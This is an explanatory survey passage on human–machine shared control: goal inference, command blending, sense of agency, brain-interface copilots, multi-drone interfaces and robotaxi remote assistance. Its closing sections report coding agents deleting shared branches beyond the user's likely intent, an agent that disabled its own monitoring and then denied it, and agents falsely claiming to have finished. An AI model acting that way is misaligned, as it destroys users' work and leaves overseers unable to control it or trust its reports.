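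This multiplication is valid only if the two cues are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. A camera picture that swaps left and right would break that assumption, because the operator would both push the joystick toward the wrong side and say the wrong side. Ten joystick readings within one second aren't independent cues either, and software that multiplies them as if they were will soon assign a probability near 1 to something with little evidence for it.

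The "three times" has to come from a model of how people steer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people tend to choose movements that bring the arm closer to their goal without much effort. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compares the operator's path so far with the shortest path to each object. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to one cup, that cup is probably not the goal. On recorded movements, this method identified the right object much earlier than a rule that chose the nearest one. But some people moved one joint at a time, which doesn't look like a short path to any object.

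People also change their minds, and *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes tests in which they switch goals in the middle of a reach. Evidence from before the switch then favors the old goal. If the operator in the example now wants the right cup, and each push to the right is three times as likely when that cup is the goal, the odds for the left cup fall from 24 to 8, then to 2.7, then to 0.9. The right cup becomes the better guess only after the third push.

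### Mixing the two commands

The usual way to combine the commands is a weighted average:

$$\text{output} = (1 - a) \times \text{person's command} + a \times \text{machine's command}$$

The person steers alone when *a* = 0, and the machine steers alone when *a* = 1. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older kinds of assistance, including virtual fixtures, fit this formula. In most designs, the machine's weight *a* rises with the estimated probability of the goal.

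That rule causes trouble when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the machine's weight is 0.96 and the operator, who now wants the right cup, pushes right at 5 cm/s while the machine heads left at 5 cm/s. The output is 0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 5 = −4.6, so the arm continues left at 4.6 cm/s, hardly slower than if nobody had touched the joystick. A driver with a guided steering wheel would feel the opposing force and could push harder, but an operator can't push a joystick any further once it reaches its stop.

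*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that operators often lose authority when the machine predicts their intention with high confidence. Many systems count closeness to an object as evidence that the person wants it, so if a robot arm moves toward the wrong cup, the system's confidence peaks as the arm reaches it. The person can therefore lose authority just as the mistake becomes obvious and they try to correct it.

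Averaging can fail even when both commands are sensible. If a person steers a wheelchair to the left of a post and the software steers to the right, the average runs into the post. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns that a blend may be worse than either command alone. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* instead uses both inputs to choose the next nearby point to head for, so the motors follow one consistent plan. Another method feeds the person's command into the machine's planning, so only the machine's command reaches the robot. According to *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), people are less comfortable with this, although they sometimes perform better.

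### What a wrong guess costs

Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students control a robot arm by moving their own arm in front of a camera. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the trials, the experimenters told the robot which object was the target. In the other half, the software assumed it was the nearer one until the student's movements came closer to the correct one. With "timid" help, the weight given to the machine's plan rose with the machine's confidence but never reached 1. With "aggressive" help, the machine took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

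A grasp took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong guesses added 30.1 seconds, and aggressive help added 19.4 seconds overall. The second figure makes aggressive help look worse than it would be in practice, because the system guessed wrong half the time and few designers would build one that did. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time if fewer than 16% of guesses are wrong. Together, these figures imply that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the guess was right and added about 48 when it was wrong.

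By this standard, the joystick nudge alone, with its 25% chance of error, doesn't justify aggressive help, but the nudge and the spoken word together, with a 4% chance, do. However, the threshold is based on only eight people and one mixture of easy and hard grasps. It also takes only time into account, so it would have to be much lower for an arm holding hot soup.

Errors are worse when the person's goal is missing from the machine's list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 18 people and a joystick-controlled robot arm. In one task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and one version of the assistance had only those two on its list. The arm kept turning towards one or the other while people tried to steer between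 them, and they did significantly better with no assistance. A second version, which found the objects with a camera on the robot's wrist, didn't have this problem.

### Giving the person a way back

The machine can ask the person to confirm its guess. If the guess has a 75% chance of being right, acting on it would lead to a wrong reach about one time in four, which a question such as "the left cup?" could prevent. But a question takes time, and someone using a brain interface has to answer through the same noisy channel that carried the original command. Asking makes most sense when the leading goals have similar probabilities and a mistake would have serious consequences.

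The machine can also move in a way that reveals its guess. If two cups stand close together, the shortest path to one looks much like the shortest path to the other, and the operator can't tell which the arm is heading for. Liu and colleagues' software therefore scores each possible movement by how much likelier it would be if the person wanted the inferred cup than if they wanted the most easily confused alternative:

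$$\text{legibility} = \log \frac{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{inferred goal})}{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{closest rival})}$$

A movement that suits both cups equally scores 0, and one that is three times more likely for the left cup scores about 1.1. The software adds this score to a measure of progress, so the arm swings out to the side early enough for the operator to notice. In a simulation with 20 people and an experiment with a real arm and 15 people, participants understood the inferred goal better and steered less than with ordinary assistance. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) argues that motion alone may not reveal the inferred goal, and studies the use of pictures and sounds to show it, with 25 people.

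Liu and colleagues also limit the machine's authority when confidence in the guess is low, giving the machine no extra weight below 60%. Close to the cup, the machine's weight rises 37.5% of the way to its maximum at 75% confidence and 90% of the way at 96%.

A simpler method is to put a fixed cap on the machine's weight. Belsare and colleagues set the cap at 0.8, and they credit it with letting people eventually override the confused robot. The cap is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because in the cup example a weight of 0.8 gives 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, so the arm still moves the wrong way at 3 cm/s. The person prevails only once the machine's confidence drops, or if the two commands aren't directly opposed. The cap would have to be 0.5 to guarantee that a full push at least stops an equally fast machine, and that would give up much of the machine's help. Dragan and Srinivasa proved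 that, apart from one contrived exception, the person can always get an arm under blended control moving again, but they did not prove that it will then go where the person wants.

*BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for teaching robots by correcting them, gives the person's command more weight when it differs from the machine's, when the person pushes hard, or when the machine is in an unfamiliar situation. This rule suits someone who has a good controller and pushes deliberately. With scalp signals, much of the disagreement is noise, so the machine would withdraw its help when the person needed it most.

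All these remedies depend on the software's estimates, so the person also needs an override that works regardless of them. Designs differ in what happens when the operator lets go. Liu and colleagues' arm continues on its own, which is convenient if its estimate is right. The arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) moves only while someone is using the joystick. A person who drops the joystick in alarm would therefore stop the second arm but give the first full control.

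For people who can't use their hands, the override may be another bodily signal. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) gave a paralysed man a brain-controlled cursor for speed and steering, and later added a "click" that brought the vehicle to a full stop in a simulated town. The click is quick, but if the system fails to decode his brain signals, the brake may fail too. A signal from a different source, such as the jaw muscles, would avoid that.

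### Doing better and feeling in control

The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. One theory holds that people compare expected and observed outcomes, and feel less agency when the two differ. Collier and colleagues tested how this feeling changes with the weight given to the machine's input. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can, with the weight set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The software was given the goal. The joystick always determined the speed, so the machine could change only the arm's direction.

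As the weight increased, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. Across trials, sense of agency correlated positively with path length (0.52). The loss of agency seems to come from seeing the arm move in a direction other than the one commanded. It can't have come from wrong guesses, since there weren't any, or from being unable to stop the arm. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle between the commanded and actual directions could serve as a running estimate of lost agency.

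Belsare and colleagues' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show a similar split between feeling helped and feeling in control.

| Task | Assistance | Helpful | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching between two objects | None | 2.06 | 5.78 |
| | Target missing from list | 1.83 | 4.06 |
| | Camera finds objects | 5.16 | 4.67 |
| Stocking a shelf | None | 2.17 | 6.22 |
| | List of objects | 5.00 | 4.50 |
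| | Camera finds objects | 6.11 | 4.61 |

People stocked the shelf faster and moved the joystick less with either kind of help than with none. They rated their control highest when steering alone, though the differences were not statistically reliable. Most preferred the camera-based help for these two tasks. Three of the 18 preferred no help in every task they did.

People can also feel in control when they are not. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students followed the robot's movements under aggressive help without realising that it had stopped obeying them, because the motion matched what they intended. *Control Without Control* (2026) makes something similar a design goal, proposing that robots which respond to people's natural behaviour can let them feel in control without giving explicit commands. Such a robot may be pleasant to live with, but someone who has never needed to correct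 it may not know how.

Assistance can increase a person's sense of agency. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* reviews experiments in which this happened when the unassisted controls had unpredictable delays or other disturbances, even if people knew they were being helped. If a person's own commands rarely have the intended effect, assistance can bring the outcome closer to what they expected. With a good joystick, assistance more often moves the outcome further from what they expected.

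Which part of the movement the person controls may matter as much as the overall weight given to their commands. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), clinicians used a robot in a laboratory set-up to steer a guidewire, a thin wire threaded through blood vessels. More autonomy did not consistently improve performance or acceptance. In one mode the AI moved the wire forwards and backwards, and in another it only rotated the wire. Participants said that controlling the forward movement themselves let them slow down or stop before critical forks. Averaging their commands with the AI's would not have given them this control.

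### Brain signals with an AI copilot

Some brain interfaces need little guesswork. In formal tests, the implanted interface in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* decoded a paralysed man's attempted speech with more than 99% word accuracy. Scalp electrodes avoid surgery but yield far less information, so a copilot, software that infers the user's goal and helps to reach it, is more obviously useful with them.

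In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked with three healthy people and one man whose legs were paralysed. The man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both, or kept still, and the software translated these four states into cursor movement. The cursor had to reach one of eight targets and stay there for half a second. An AI copilot estimated which target the person wanted and drew the cursor towards it.

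*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, in the published version of the study, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with the copilot, and the healthy participants 2.1 times as many. Lee and colleagues' earlier account shows that the gain came after people reached the target. With the copilot, they first touched it about as soon as they did without it, but the typical time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. A copilot that picked one of the eight targets at random would be right only one time in eight, so the participants' signals evidently determined the target and the copilot handled the fine positioning.

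*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) describes a second copilot that used a camera to find coloured blocks and crosses on a table. It picked up a block whenever the robot's gripper came within 2.54 cm of one, and likewise put the block down when the gripper came near a cross. Without this copilot, people had to hover over a block to grasp it. The paper's supplement gives the number of trials in which each person moved the right block to the right cross.

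| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man improved from no successes to some, but he still failed in more than two thirds of the trials. In another task, he had to move four blocks in a given order and could correct his mistakes. He ended with 93% of the blocks in the right place and typically took six and a half minutes. Being able to correct mistakes probably explains much of the difference in success. The copilot grasped any block that came within range, even if it wasn't the one he wanted. Two other people with spinal cord injuries tried the system for a day, but their signals weren't clear enough to continue.

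These figures measure success and speed but don't show whether the man felt he was moving the arm himself. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that better scores can hide a loss of control if the assistance dominates the movement, and recommends reporting when the system acted by itself, asked for confirmation or returned control. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that more assistance could reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

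Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, asked about agency. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, each directing a robot in a simulated kitchen. They selected objects by looking at them and chose actions by imagining movements, which scalp electrodes picked up. This division makes sense because people look at many things they don't want. At the lowest level of autonomy, they also steered the robot around the room with their eyes. At the middle level, they looked at a landmark and the robot drove there. At the highest, they chose a meal and the robot did the rest.

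The lowest level of automation did worst on performance, ease of use and sense of agency. People rated full automation best for workload, ease and speed, but the middle level performed as well and preserved agency to a similar degree. These results seem to contradict Collier and colleagues, but they fit the idea that assistance strengthens agency when the person's signals are unreliable. After a failed grasp, people at the lowest level had to select the object and imagine the movement again, while the fully automated robot kept trying. This difference may explain some of the frustration. Participants could cancel an action by clenching their jaw, but only before the robot began it.

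### Who should set the weight?

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the right weight depends on the situation and the individual. The most direct way to allow for this is to let people choose the weight themselves. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that started at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or near that value in 53.6% of 192 trials, was near full automation in about 20%, and was zero in 4.7%. People left the dial alone during two thirds of the trials, perhaps because they were busy with the joystick. The manufacturer's default may therefore determine the weight for many users.

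People who choose their own level of control don't necessarily choose what works best. In an earlier study that Collier and colleagues cite, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took less effort, but the group with manual control was more satisfied on average. That is a good reason to let people have manual control of an arm in their own kitchen, but a weaker reason when they are controlling a vehicle that could injure someone else.

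The system can instead adjust the weight using measurements of the operator's attention or fatigue, such as eye closure or slower responses. A tired operator would then get more help without asking. The danger is a loop in which help makes people steer less carefully, the system treats this as inattention, and it takes more control. Dragan and Srinivasa observed the first part of this loop when people moved less precisely under aggressive help, which made their goals harder to predict. The system could also measure emotion. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) tracks how operators' feelings change during two-armed remote control. None of these experiments shows that such measurements are reliable enough to use in deciding who steers.

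If the operator is unconscious, adjusting how control is shared doesn't help, and someone or something else must take over. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters doesn't need to assess the pilot, because the ground is easy to identify as a danger. It predicts the flight path and pulls up at the last moment, whether the pilot has fainted or misjudged the height. A car or wheelchair in a crowd needs an estimate of whether the person can still respond, and cars on sale already monitor their drivers for this purpose.

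The system can also use Bayes' rule to estimate whether an operator is unconscious. Suppose a camera sees the operator slump forward, and only one such slump in 1,000 means that the person is unconscious. The system asks for a reply. If alert people miss one prompt in 20 and unconscious people miss them all, each unanswered prompt multiplies the odds that the operator is unconscious by 20. The probability rises to 2% after one prompt, 29% after two and 89% after three. This calculation assumes that an alert person's misses are independent, which isn't true if every prompt is a beep and the operator is wearing headphones, so the system should try vibration or light as well.

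The rule that a person's override must always work is hard to apply when an unconscious operator may be lying on the joystick. The software can neither treat every strong push as a command nor ignore them all. One solution is to let the operator regain control at any time with a separate, deliberate action, such as pressing a button twice. While it is unclear whether the operator is conscious, the system can slow down, which gives a conscious operator time to object and reduces the harm if the operator has collapsed.

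## How do people direct several machines by speech, touch and gesture?

One person can continuously control a robot arm with a joystick but can't control six drones that way, so an operator with several machines has to command each of them less often and in less detail. The operator can give a drone a point to fly to instead of steering it. With more capable software, the operator can give the whole team a goal, such as finding a missing walker, and the software decides which drone flies where. Many systems still let the operator give more detailed commands. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue interface in which the operator can assign parts of the search area to particular drones, or take one over manually to look more closely at a possible target.

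### One order, from voice to flight

An operator might say "search this area" while circling part of a map with a finger. The words give the action and the circle shows where to do it. Without the words, the circle could equally mean "keep out".

First, speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the map software turns the finger's path into a closed shape with coordinates. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, add a small language model that turns the text into an order for drones. The order contains one of 13 actions, the drone or team that should carry it out, details such as a location, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model also corrects misheard words, changing "drone too" to "drone two" and "Sophie" to "show feed", and lowers the confidence by at least 0.1 when it does.

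The system then has to match the spoken command to the gesture. The word "this" doesn't identify a place without the circle, so the software looks for a gesture that the operator made at about the same time. It can pick the wrong one if the operator circles two places in quick succession, which is a reason to highlight the chosen shape on the map.

Joining speech and gesture can also correct recognition errors. Suppose a speech recogniser gives odds of 3 to 2 that an operator said "aerial", meaning a radio mast, rather than "area". If operators circle areas nine times as often as they circle masts, which they would normally just tap, then a circle changes the odds to 18 to 3 in favour of "area", or about 86%. These figures are invented, but robots use the same method to guess a goal from several cues.

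Pointing can be imprecise. *IntenBot* (2026) combines speech with casual glances and finger-pointing, and uses a language model to work out which object the person meant. This should be easy if the person says "cup" and waves towards a table with one cup, and much harder if there are six. *Just Like This* (2026) compares speech alone with speech plus pointing for changing a virtual castle, and pointing again shows what the words refer to.

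The operator has to resolve whatever is still unclear. Ameri and colleagues use two confidence thresholds. If these were 0.6 and 0.85, the system would carry out an order at 0.9, ask for confirmation at 0.7 and ask the operator to repeat the order at 0.5. If several drones fit the order, the system asks which one the operator means or highlights the candidates. Aborting a mission always requires confirmation. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) instead turns a few keywords into four possible commands and lets the user pick one. This saves the user from rephrasing, but the right command may not be among the four.

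Gestures cannot resolve some ambiguities in ordinary language. "Stop what you are doing" could mean "suspend", which makes a drone hover, or "abort", which sends it home or makes it land. Ameri and colleagues' system often confused the two. Overall, it got both the action and the drone right for 70% of orders in clean audio and 63% in noise, compared with 51% and 42% without the repair of sound-alike words. The repair also reduced the rate of wrongly executed critical orders in noise from 41% to 15%.

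These tests used computer-generated voices, some of which even people found hard to understand, and nobody was there to reject wrong orders at the confirmation step. Real operators might therefore do better, though they also hesitate and rephrase. The confidence thresholds are a weaker safeguard than they look because the language model assigns its own confidence scores, so they catch an error only if the model gave it a low score.

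Once the order is clear, the system makes a plan and displays it. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the operator types one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A model that can read images marks up to 15 places to inspect on an older aerial map. A fixed program then divides these places among up to five drones in a way meant to keep the longest route short. In a prototype, a language model wrote the code for this step, and one model changed the scale of the coordinates without any warning, which shifted every route.

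The operator sees the marked places before the drones leave and can compare them with what they had in mind. In 255 simulated missions, the drones found the incident 244 times. In five of the 11 failures, no marked place was near the incident, which an operator who knew the area might have noticed on the map. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its onboard software missed it, so checking the plan would not have helped.

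Executing a mission also leaves the operator with pictures to check, typically 37, and not all of them showed the incident. Wildfire missions were the worst, with typically 43% of the pictures showing no sign of the fire. At an assumed five seconds per picture, checking 37 takes about three minutes, which is longer than the 142 seconds of flight time saved by using five drones instead of one. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown how many errors people would catch.

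### Plays and the IMPACT control station

*Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes how an operator can direct autonomous systems by calling a "play", a prepared software solution, when the situation requires it. Similarly, a coach in team sports can call a rehearsed play without telling each player where to run.

In the 2010s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a control station that applies this approach to defending a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator calls a play by giving its type and location, for example air surveillance of a certain building. The software recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and conditions, and plans the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The operator can leave every detail to the software, specify some details, or steer a vehicle manually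 with keyboard and mouse. Specifying details makes sense when the operator has information the software lacks, such as that poor visibility calls for a different camera.

Operators can call and edit plays by mouse, touchscreen or speech. To give a spoken order, they hold down a pedal or press a bar on the screen, so that the system doesn't mistake conversation for commands. The station then shows what it has recognised.

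In the first test, six people with experience of drones or base security directed six vehicles for 20 minutes. They mostly used the mouse. Two tried speech and one tried touch, which never led to a correctly completed play. The touch icons were about 6 mm across, although a US military standard recommends 15 mm. The speech recogniser got about 22% of words wrong even when people used permitted phrases. If errors were independent, it would get every word of a four-word order right only 37% of the time (0.78⁴). Errors tend to cluster, so the real share was probably higher, but people sometimes had to repeat a command several times.

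For the second test, the laboratory made the icons slightly larger and expanded the vocabulary from 84 words to 322. Eight operators directed 12 vehicles in hour-long missions, with 25 plays to choose from. They called 385 plays with the mouse, three by speech and none by touch. The recogniser still got 23% of words wrong in permitted phrases, and 34% when other phrases were included. Spoken plays took 14 minutes on average because two operators went on to other tasks before confirming theirs, so a confirmation step that can stop a misheard order can also delay a correct one.

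Operators performed better on several measures with IMPACT than with a control system that had no plays. Speech and touch can hardly explain the improvement, since almost nobody used them to call plays.

The mouse did well partly because the operators had a free hand and were already looking at the map. They mostly used speech to ask for information, such as which vehicle could reach the parked aircraft fastest. Mishearing does less harm with a question, where it wastes a few seconds, than with an order, where it can send a vehicle to the wrong place. In an earlier flight demonstration, pilots also responded faster to events when they called plays by speech, because they could skip the menus.

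Drivers of automated cars benefited more from a combined interface. In *A multimodal human-machine interface enabling situation-adaptive control inputs for highly automated vehicles*, Ishikawa, Manawadu and colleagues (2017) had people in a driving simulator request manoeuvres such as overtaking and parking by touchscreen, hand gesture or a haptic control. People had a lower workload and made fewer input errors with all three available than with only one. The touchscreen suited commands that involve a place, such as where to park, and the haptic control suited urgent ones. In IMPACT, the mouse could do everything, so operators had little reason to switch. An extra way of giving commands seems worth having when it handles one kind of command better than the others do, and much less so when it only duplicates them.

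### When a language model writes the plan

Someone has to prepare every play in advance. A language model can plan for a request that nobody foresaw, but it may put the steps in the wrong order or assign a robot a job it can't do. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a language model with fixed rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which things must happen, such as rescuing the injured before fighting fires. A program works out which task sequences the rules permit. The language model breaks each task into steps, a scheduler assigns the steps to robots, and the operator can check and correct the result.

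With this system, one operator supervised 40 simulated robots at a chemical plant. The robots dealt with 41 tasks in 11 minutes, but the operator had to work almost continuously, making 140 inputs, or one every 4.7 seconds.

In a separate comparison, 18 volunteers intervened an average of 0.79 times with the system and 3.49 times with manual planning. They rated their workload 49% lower with the system, but their heart rate and skin response indicated a drop in stress of only about 11%. Fewer interventions aren't always better, though. Experts using the system intervened more often than beginners (1.1 times against 0.3), and their plans scored higher (9.8 against 9.0). When Chen and colleagues removed human checking altogether, the quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9.

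Tests with real machines have been smaller. Chen and colleagues' trial with real robots had three operators for eight robots, and each operator intervened 16 times in ten minutes. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) had language models command four drones in simulation but only two real ones, because the Wi-Fi connections of three or more interfered with one another. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), seven volunteers each gave one instruction to each of two robot arms, and the software planned all 14 as intended. That is encouraging, but a system that misplanned one instruction in ten would still plan all 14 correctly almost a quarter of the time.

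Planning also takes time. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robots judged recordings of drones under different kinds of control. They found a language-model system less attractive because of its delays on complex tasks.

### How many machines can one person handle?

The usual estimate, fan-out, compares two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Musić and Hirche, in *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, give the formula:

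$$\text{machines per operator} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs the operator for 15. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator can attend to four others, so the estimate is 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. If a play replaces several menu steps and cuts the interaction to 10 seconds, the estimate rises to 7.

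Five machines is the maximum, because five interactions of 15 seconds fill the whole 75-second cycle and leave the operator no time for anything else, such as looking at the map. The formula also assumes identical machines that work independently and need help one after another. Barnes and colleagues point out that neglect and interaction times are useful only if the operator's attention can follow a predictable schedule, which combat often makes impossible.

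To see how much the schedule matters, we can keep the same averages but let the times vary at random. A standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times then gives a 55% chance that at least two of the five drones need help at any moment. A drone waits about 19 seconds on average before the operator turns to it. If all five need help at once, the last one waits a minute on average.

Switching between machines also takes time, because the operator has to work out what the next drone was doing. If this takes 5 seconds, a 15-second interaction becomes 20 seconds and the estimate falls from 5 drones to 4. The loss is greater when interactions are short. A 10-second interaction becomes 15 seconds, and the estimate falls from 7 drones to 5. With switching time included, the faster command adds only one drone, from 4 to 5, instead of two.

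More autonomy lengthens the neglect time and so raises the estimate. But Musić and Hirche warn that operators become less aware of what a robot team is doing as it does more by itself. An operator who returns to a drone after ten minutes will probably need longer to understand its situation than one who looked a minute ago, and the formula leaves out this extra time.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured pilots' awareness directly. Six experienced drone pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature city in which simulated drones were inspecting buildings. The pilots could let the drones work automatically, change a drone's route by placing points in the miniature, or fly one manually. Three times in each seven-minute mission, the experimenters paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

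| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The fan-out formula gave 10.6 drones for this task, which Xu and colleagues call an upper bound. By ten drones, the pilots had already lost much of their awareness of individual drones, although they still had a fair idea of how the mission was going. Losing track of individual drones is more dangerous than losing track of the mission, because a pilot has to know which drone has lost its position signal to help it.

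Larger fleets still inspected more points in total, about 198 with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15. But with 15 drones, some pilots stopped improving the routes and mostly dealt with alerts. One thought five would be comfortable in the real world and ten "pushing it". With only six pilots, the exact scores are rough, but the practical limit was evidently well below the fleet size that output alone would favour.

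### Warning someone who isn't there

Remote operators can't feel a machine shake or hear its engine labouring, so they depend on noticing its alerts. *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) tested warnings for people supervising a simulated crop sprayer. Participants sat in a tractor cab and searched the internet on an upper screen while a lower screen showed the sprayer.

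Visual warnings worked best and vibration worst when Ezeagba tested each sense separately. People responded to visual warnings fastest and understood them best, and 84% preferred them. Studies of takeover requests to drivers found almost the reverse, with a visual signal alone usually being a poor choice. The results probably differ because these supervisors were already looking at a screen just above the warning, while many of the drivers were looking at a phone. A supervisor who walks away from the desk would be in a situation closer to the drivers'.

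The results for pairs of signals are less consistent. In quiet surroundings, people responded faster to a visual signal paired with vibration than to one paired with sound. With tractor noise there was no significant difference, although one would expect noise to increase vibration's advantage. In another of Ezeagba's experiments, people without farming experience responded faster to the pairing with sound, while farmers preferred the pairing with vibration. A supervision centre would therefore do better to test warnings on its own staff in its own noise than to adopt the best pair from one experiment. In a study of hazard monitoring around a vehicle, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a vibrating vest raised people's own ratings of their awareness without adding to their workload.

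### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

The largest ratios of machines to people in this field come from driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars each. If a request took 30 seconds to answer, each car would have to go at least 21 minutes between requests, according to the fan-out formula. The actual minimum is somewhat lower because parked cars reduce the load.

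Such a ratio is possible because the assistants don't watch the cars. They respond to requests from the cars, which can accept or reject their advice. They have minimal direct control. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but had never done so outside training. An assistant is therefore not in charge of a car as a driver can be, and has no particular reason to know about a mistake the car makes without requesting help.

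On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also hit mobile networks and that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and late answers added to the congestion. A signal between the car and the person normally takes about a quarter of a second or less, so at least part of the delay came from waiting for a person to respond.

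The fan-out formula handles this case worst, because one cause made many cars need help at the same time. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, so an assistant might have had to free one car before another could move. Assistants who handle each car as a separate request can easily miss this. An order to a whole group, similar to a play, might have helped with the backlog. One person could have confirmed that all the lights in a district were out, instead of many people confirming it junction by junction.

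Staffing for the average day is therefore not enough, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies prepare for worse days. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies, including Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and found large differences in remote assistants' qualifications and response times, and in how many worked overseas. The office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver, since nobody on board can act while the request waits in the queue.

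## Does talking with the system help people know when to overrule it?

A driver whose car slows down on an empty motorway can't tell why from the pedals, but can ask if the car can hold a conversation. The answer might be a stopped lorry around the next bend, in which case the driver should let the car slow down, or a speed limit that the car misread from a sign on a slip road, in which case the driver should overrule it. The driver can also state a constraint that no button covers, such as avoiding a road that flooded last night, and negotiate over a plan and confirm it before the car acts.

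Finding out whether talking with a system improves people's decisions is harder than finding out whether they like it. The most informative recent experiments involve software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. Experimenters can plant a mistake in an agent's work and count how many people catch it.

### Five steps from request to report

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program in which developers try out changes. The agent selected branches on the shared server by name and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

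A safer exchange would have had five steps. The user makes the request. The agent restates it precisely enough for the user to spot a misunderstanding, for example by saying that it will delete 14 branches on this computer and none on the server. It then proposes deleting them and says what it is unsure about. The main program already contains the changes from 12 of the branches, but the agent can't find the changes from the other two anywhere else. The user answers "delete the 12 and keep the other two". Finally, the agent reports which branches it deleted and how to restore them.

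The restatement has to be more specific than the request. "I'll clean up your old branches" would fit both readings, so the user would agree to it without learning which one the system will act on. The approval should also name the action, so that it is clear exactly what the user has agreed to.

An agent's final report helps only if it is true. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a more ordinary error in a survey of 203 developers, 41% of whom said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A log that the agent can't edit would be a better basis for the report than the agent's own account, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what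 their agents did.

### When "continue" becomes permission

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, use system logs to reconstruct an incident at a university laboratory that shows how an approval can go wrong. An agent had recommended installing a software tool. A second agent, whose job was to review the first one's work, objected, and the lead researcher decided against the installation. The reviewing agent told the first to "stand down", and the first agent acknowledged the message.

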